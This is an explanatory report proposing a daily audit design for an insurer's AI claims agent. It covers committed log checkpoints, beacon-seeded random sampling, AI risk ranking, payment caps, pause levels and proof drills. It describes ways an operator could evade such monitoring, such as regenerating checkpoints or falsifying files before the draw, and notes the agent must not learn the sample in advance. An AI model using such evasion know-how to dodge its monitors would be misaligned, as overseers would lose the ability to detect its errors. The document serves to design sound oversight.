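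Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, attribute the slow adoption of continuous auditing largely to the number of exceptions, or transactions flagged as suspicious. When auditors can't follow them all up, they go back to sampling or switch the system off. The same problem came up in a pilot at Siemens in 2006. Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, considered it critical to prevent alarm floods, so they ranked the alarms in a hierarchy and sent each kind to a particular role.

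Fixed rules make it hard to control how many exceptions auditors have to review. If a rule that flags payments over $50,000 produces 10,000 exceptions, an auditor can raise the limit to $75,000 but won't know how many exceptions remain until the system has run again. Svanberg and colleagues instead trained a model on the records of Sweden's government pensions agency, where an expert had labelled 6,538 of 131,039 people's entries as wrong. The model gives each entry a probability of error, and auditors set the cut-off according to how many files they have time to read.

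That method needs many known errors to learn from. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, and advise against the method when fewer than 0.5% of entries are wrong. The insurer's ordinary errors, at 2%, are common enough. Its severe errors are fifty times rarer than the 0.5% minimum, and collecting 1,000 of them would take more than five years even if somebody found every one. A language model can rank claims without this training, but the insurer then has to check the ranking's accuracy some other way.

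Vasarhelyi reports that auditors typically worked from a few days of data, and that some found the continuous audit unappealing. It cost more to start than a traditional audit, and most organisations probably lacked the experience to set sensible alarm levels. US law also requires outside auditors to be strongly independent, so it was unclear whether they could run a continuous audit for a company whose accounts they audited.

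### What auditors and supervisors are doing about agents

Large audit firms now use AI agents in their own work. Alkan reports in *Audit's not-so-secret agents* that EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, and that EY handed part of that work to agents in April 2026. KPMG and Deloitte have built agents into their platforms too. Alkan distinguishes this from auditing the AI that clients use, and companies seem much less ready for that. In a Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders, 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days.

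Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem*, which concerns companies much like the insurer, argues that when agents make thousands of decisions a day, auditing has to become continuous and draw mainly on telemetry, the data that software sends out about its own operation. It also acknowledges that no method for auditing agents has been universally adopted. Auditors need to compare telemetry with an outside record, as they would any other log, and Deloitte says an independent auditor should examine its completeness and reliability, among other things.

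In a survey of 213 internal audit leaders for Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*, fewer than 30% felt confident auditing AI-related risks. In its August announcement of expanded AI assurance services, Deloitte (2026) reported that only 21% of companies had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Both Optro and Deloitte sell products or services in this field, so they have an interest in finding that organizations are unprepared.

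Financial supervisors have mostly issued guidance. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a June 2026 consultation by the board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The consultation lists 12 sound practices for adopting AI, and its advice on human oversight reflects how little people can review at scale. Singapore's central bank and a group of financial companies followed in July with a framework for safeguards that work while an agent is running, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Revised US guidance for banks on managing model risk expressly excludes agents because they are new and changing fast, as quintona notes in the personal blog post *Agent Risk Management*. Alkan reports that Germany's audit standards body has issued PS 861, a standard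 for auditing AI systems.

Guidance and product launches are much easier to find than published counts of the bad decisions that daily audits of agents catch. The design below is therefore a proposal. Its parts work separately, but the insurer would have to test them together.

### Fixing the records before drawing the sample

If the insurer knows which 30 of the day's files the auditor will open, it can tidy up only those. It should therefore commit to its records before anyone, including the auditor, can know which files will be sampled.

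At midnight, the insurer closes the day's log and sends the auditor the checkpoint, the short signed summary that would expose any later change. The auditor notes when it arrived. Ten minutes later, a program takes the next number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. One such service, drand, is run jointly by several organisations, so no single one of them controls the result. The program then calculates each draw:

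claim to review = remainder of H(random number, checkpoint, draw number) ÷ 5,000

H is a hash function, and the remainder, from 0 to 4,999, gives the position of one claim on the day's numbered list. If a claim comes up twice, the program draws again. Anyone who has the checkpoint and the published number can repeat the calculation and get the same 30 claims. Colorado's election audits follow a similar order. Counties hand over their ballot records, and then officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose which ballots to check.

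Suppose the insurer wants to hide the day's 300 wrongful burst-pipe refusals. If it knew the sample in advance, it would need to falsify only about two files. Under this procedure it can't know the sample, so it has to falsify all 300 before midnight or accept an 84% chance that at least one turns up in the sample. The agent can't learn the sample in advance either.

The outside random number is essential. If the program calculated the draws from the checkpoint alone, the insurer could add a space to one log entry, see which claims the new checkpoint selected, and repeat this until the sample contained none of the 300. That would take about six attempts on average, which a computer could make almost instantly. The auditor must also specify in advance which published number will be used and refuse a second checkpoint for the same day. Otherwise, an insurer that disliked the sample could claim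 a technical fault and submit a new log.

Several kinds of cheating remain possible. The harness can still write a false entry before midnight. A claim that isn't on the list can't be drawn, so the list should come from the web portal and not from the agent's log. The insurer could also swap a document in a selected file after the draw unless the log contained a hash of that document. It could also report that a selected file was lost, so the auditor should count a missing file as a failure, since otherwise losing files would be the easiest way to pass.

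### One day at the insurer

On an ordinary Tuesday, the agent settles 5,000 claims. The results below are invented, but the error rates match those used so far.

| Check | Decisions covered | Result | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5,000 | 40 wrong deductibles | 2 hours |
| Comparison with the portal, bank and mail system | 5,000 | 12 mismatches, 11 of them due to timing | 2 hours |
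| AI ranking | 5,000 | An order of suspicion | None |
| Human review, chosen for risk | 30 | 12 ordinary errors, 1 severe | 5 hours |
| Human review, random | 30 | 1 ordinary error | 5 hours |

Software recalculates every deductible and looks for payments without the required grant. It also reconciles the agent's log with the outside records. Timing explains every mismatch except one, a €3,200 payment that the bank made but that is missing from the agent's log, so somebody has to find out who sent it.

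The 30 reviews chosen for risk begin with the day's five refused large home claims, because those can do the most harm. The other 25 are the claims the AI auditor finds most suspicious. Reading a fixed number from the top of a ranking limits how many exceptions need review, whatever the false-positive rate, but bad decisions further down the list go unread. Svanberg and colleagues cite a US county where auditors looking for duplicate payments ranked suspicious cases this way and found 57% to 75% of the errors after following up only 15% of the cases.

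The severe error is a refused house claim. The reviewer, who had the fire brigade's report as well as the claim file, noticed that the investigator's report described a different house.

The program draws the 30 random claims from all 5,000, including those the AI ranked highest. About five claims a month will belong to both groups and count in both. The reviewers shouldn't know why they received a particular file, or they may read the random ones less carefully.

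### Why the two groups need separate analysis

After 30 such days, reviewers have read 900 random files and 900 chosen for risk. Suppose they found 18 ordinary errors in the first group and 360 in the second. The random group gives an error rate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points. Pooling the groups would give 378 errors in 1,800 files, or 21%, which would imply 31,500 wrong decisions that month instead of about 3,000.

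The insurer should correct every error found in the risk group, but the number of errors there depends on how the AI auditor ranks decisions as well as on how well the agent makes them. If the share of errors in that group fell from 40% to 15%, the agent might have improved, or the AI auditor might have become worse at spotting its mistakes. If the error rate in the random group had not changed, the AI auditor would be the more likely cause.

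The random group provides much less information about severe errors. If none of the 900 random reviews finds one, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.33% on the severe error rate, about 33 times the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000. At that upper bound, the month would include about 500 severe errors, compared with 15 at the assumed rate. Even if a new model version made severe errors ten times as common, a month's random sample would still contain none 41% of the time.

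The insurer would be wrong to add the 900 clean or corrected files from the risk group and claim a bound of 0.17%, because the AI auditor chose those files. If the auditor can't recognise a certain kind of severe error, it will leave that kind out however many files people read. Suppose reviewers found seven severe errors in the risk group that month, so the insurer knows there were at least seven. If it had also planted 20 known severe errors and the ranking had put 10 of them among the cases for review, it could reasonably estimate a total of about 14, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones.

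### Caps, delays and rollback

The insurer can't afford enough random reviews to rule out hundreds of severe decisions a month, so it has to limit the harm that an undetected one can do. For payments, the calculation is simple:

largest loss = daily limit × days until somebody stops the payments

Suppose the payment program lets the agent send no more than €50,000 a day to any one account without a person's approval. If the agent starts paying a fraudulent builder on Friday and nobody examines the mismatches until Monday morning, the insurer can lose at most €150,000 to that account. The daily limit applies even if the AI auditor and every reviewer miss the fraud. The insurer also needs a daily limit on total payments across all accounts, because a fraudster can open several.

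A payment cap doesn't limit wrongful refusals, but the insurer could cap refusals too. The agent refused 800 claims on the day of the burst-pipe fault. With a limit of 600 refusals a day, the last 200 would have waited for a person, who would probably have noticed how many were for burst pipes.

Delaying payments and letters gives the daily audit time to catch mistakes. If payments leave at noon on the following day, the insurer can correct the 40 wrong deductibles before any customer receives the wrong amount. A refusal letter for a large home claim can wait until a person has read the file, so the family whose file contained the wrong report never receives one. Every customer waits a little longer, which is easy to justify for a refusal worth €300,000 but may be hard to justify for a €90 travel claim.

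Rollback means undoing what the agent has done. The insurer can return to the previous model version within minutes if it has kept that version and its instructions. Undoing the decisions takes longer, because somebody has to find all the claims that share the fault, reopen them and pay the customers. But a late payment doesn't undo the months a family spent in temporary housing, and nobody can recall medical records that the agent sent to a stranger. Actions whose effects can't be undone need a delay or a second approval beforehand.

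### What should pause the agent, and who acts

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) recommends circuit-breakers and tripwires, which stop an agent when something crosses a set limit. The insurer should choose the limits in advance, because a manager with 5,000 claims waiting will be inclined to keep the agent running. Pausing everything is expensive because people would have to settle the day's claims by hand, so most alarms should stop only the affected part of the work.

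Experience at AT&T suggested four levels of alarm, from faults in the audit system itself to a serious crisis. Applied to the insurer, they might look like this:

| Level | Example | Who acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the audit system | The bank's list is late | Technical staff | Large payments, if the list is still missing at noon |
| Operational problem | 40 wrong deductibles | Claims manager | Those 40 payments |
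| Matter for the auditor | A payment with no log entry | Claims manager and auditor | Payments from the login that sent it |
| Crisis | The log no longer matches its checkpoint | Top management and auditor | The agent |

The random sample can trigger a pause too. If the error rate is 2%, four or more errors would appear by chance in a random sample of 30 files only about once a year, so that result is a good reason to hold back new model versions until somebody explains it. A single confirmed severe error should pause every claim that might share its cause.

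The IIA's *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), a guide for internal auditors, makes managers responsible for risks, including monitoring them continuously and fixing the causes of problems. Internal auditors run their own tests and check whether the managers' monitoring is reliable. They can do less of the same testing if managers monitor thoroughly, but should do more if managers hardly monitor at all. At the insurer, the claims manager would therefore pay underpaid customers the rest of what they were owed, and the auditor would check a week later that the money had arrived.

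### Proof drills

Even a year of smooth daily checks may not show whether the insurer could explain one old decision to a regulator. In March 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposed a test for this in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, a team has a fixed time to reconstruct one past case from its records so that an independent reviewer can follow it from beginning to end.

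The team has to produce four things:

- a timestamped trail of the input, the AI's output, the action taken and any human changes
- the model, instructions and settings in force at the time, with the approvals for important changes
- the information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks that took place and what changed afterwards

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, though the time depends on the risk. If a team can't finish, somebody must take responsibility for closing the gap, and the team then repeats the test. Not finishing doesn't necessarily mean the team did anything wrong.

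At the insurer, the auditor might pick the refused claim for the burned house and ask for the complete file. The team may find the letter and the log entry quickly but discover that the vendor has deleted the June version of the instructions. Without those instructions, nobody can rerun the claim to test what led to the refusal. Bouzoukas proposes using a recent case, but the insurer should also include some from a year or two ago, since vendors retire models and staff leave.

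Drills are better at finding widespread gaps than rare ones. Twelve monthly drills on randomly chosen cases would have a 93% chance of including at least one failure if the insurer couldn't reconstruct one case in five, but only an 11% chance if it couldn't reconstruct one in 100. Bouzoukas gives no results from organisations that have tried the method, though cybersecurity teams commonly run similar drills to rehearse their response to an attack.

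### What it costs, and what a small organisation could keep

The Tuesday in the example took 14 hours of staff time, or two people working seven hours each. At €40 an hour, that is €560 a day, about 11 cents a claim and roughly €204,000 a year. The insurer also pays for the AI auditor and setup. The IIA warns that the technology may need significant investment over several years and that early versions may flag a large number of transactions, so the first year will probably cost much more.

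A small organisation can skip most of these measures. For example, a property manager's agent might pay 40 repair invoices each working day, or about 10,000 a year. If someone read five random invoices a week and all 260 in a year were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 115 bad payments. Sampling won't protect a firm of this size. Requiring approval for payments above €500 costs almost nothing, and comparing the agent's list of payments with the bank's takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet.

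The firm can also email each day's checkpoint to its accountant. To choose which invoices to check, the accountant can roll dice on a video call instead of using a public beacon. A proof drill every six months would show whether the firm still has the records it thinks it has. AI ranking is the easiest part to leave out, because a person can look through 40 invoices a day for anything odd.

### Does a daily auditor stay independent?

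An auditor who checks the agent every day may become part of the operation. Claims staff who know that the auditor will catch mistakes by morning may stop looking for them. The auditor's tests then become one of the insurer's own controls, and nobody independent is checking whether they work. Vasarhelyi's more ambitious plan would make this worse. Auditors would help to design, operate and modify a company's controls, and would later have to judge their own work.

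This is a good reason for the firm that audits the insurer's accounts not to run the daily checks. Internal auditors have more freedom, but the IIA warns that taking ownership of management's monitoring may impair their independence and objectivity.

An auditor becomes less independent by making the operator's decisions, not simply by checking often. A bank that sends its list of payments every day is as independent as one that sends it once a year. The insurer should therefore divide the work. The claims department runs the rules, the comparison and the AI ranking, corrects the errors, and decides in writing when a paused agent may restart. The internal auditor keeps the checkpoints, draws the random sample, has people from outside the claims department read it, and reports to the board. The payment program applies the pause rules automatically, so the auditor doesn't have to argue with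 the claims manager over each pause.

The daily auditor also has to be audited, which the outside firm can do in its few weeks a year. The firm can recalculate old random draws from the stored checkpoints and the published numbers, plant a few bad decisions to see whether the daily audit finds them, and follow some findings to see whether anyone acted on them. The internal auditor still works for the same company as the claims manager and probably knows them, which makes it harder to report that the manager's agent should stop.
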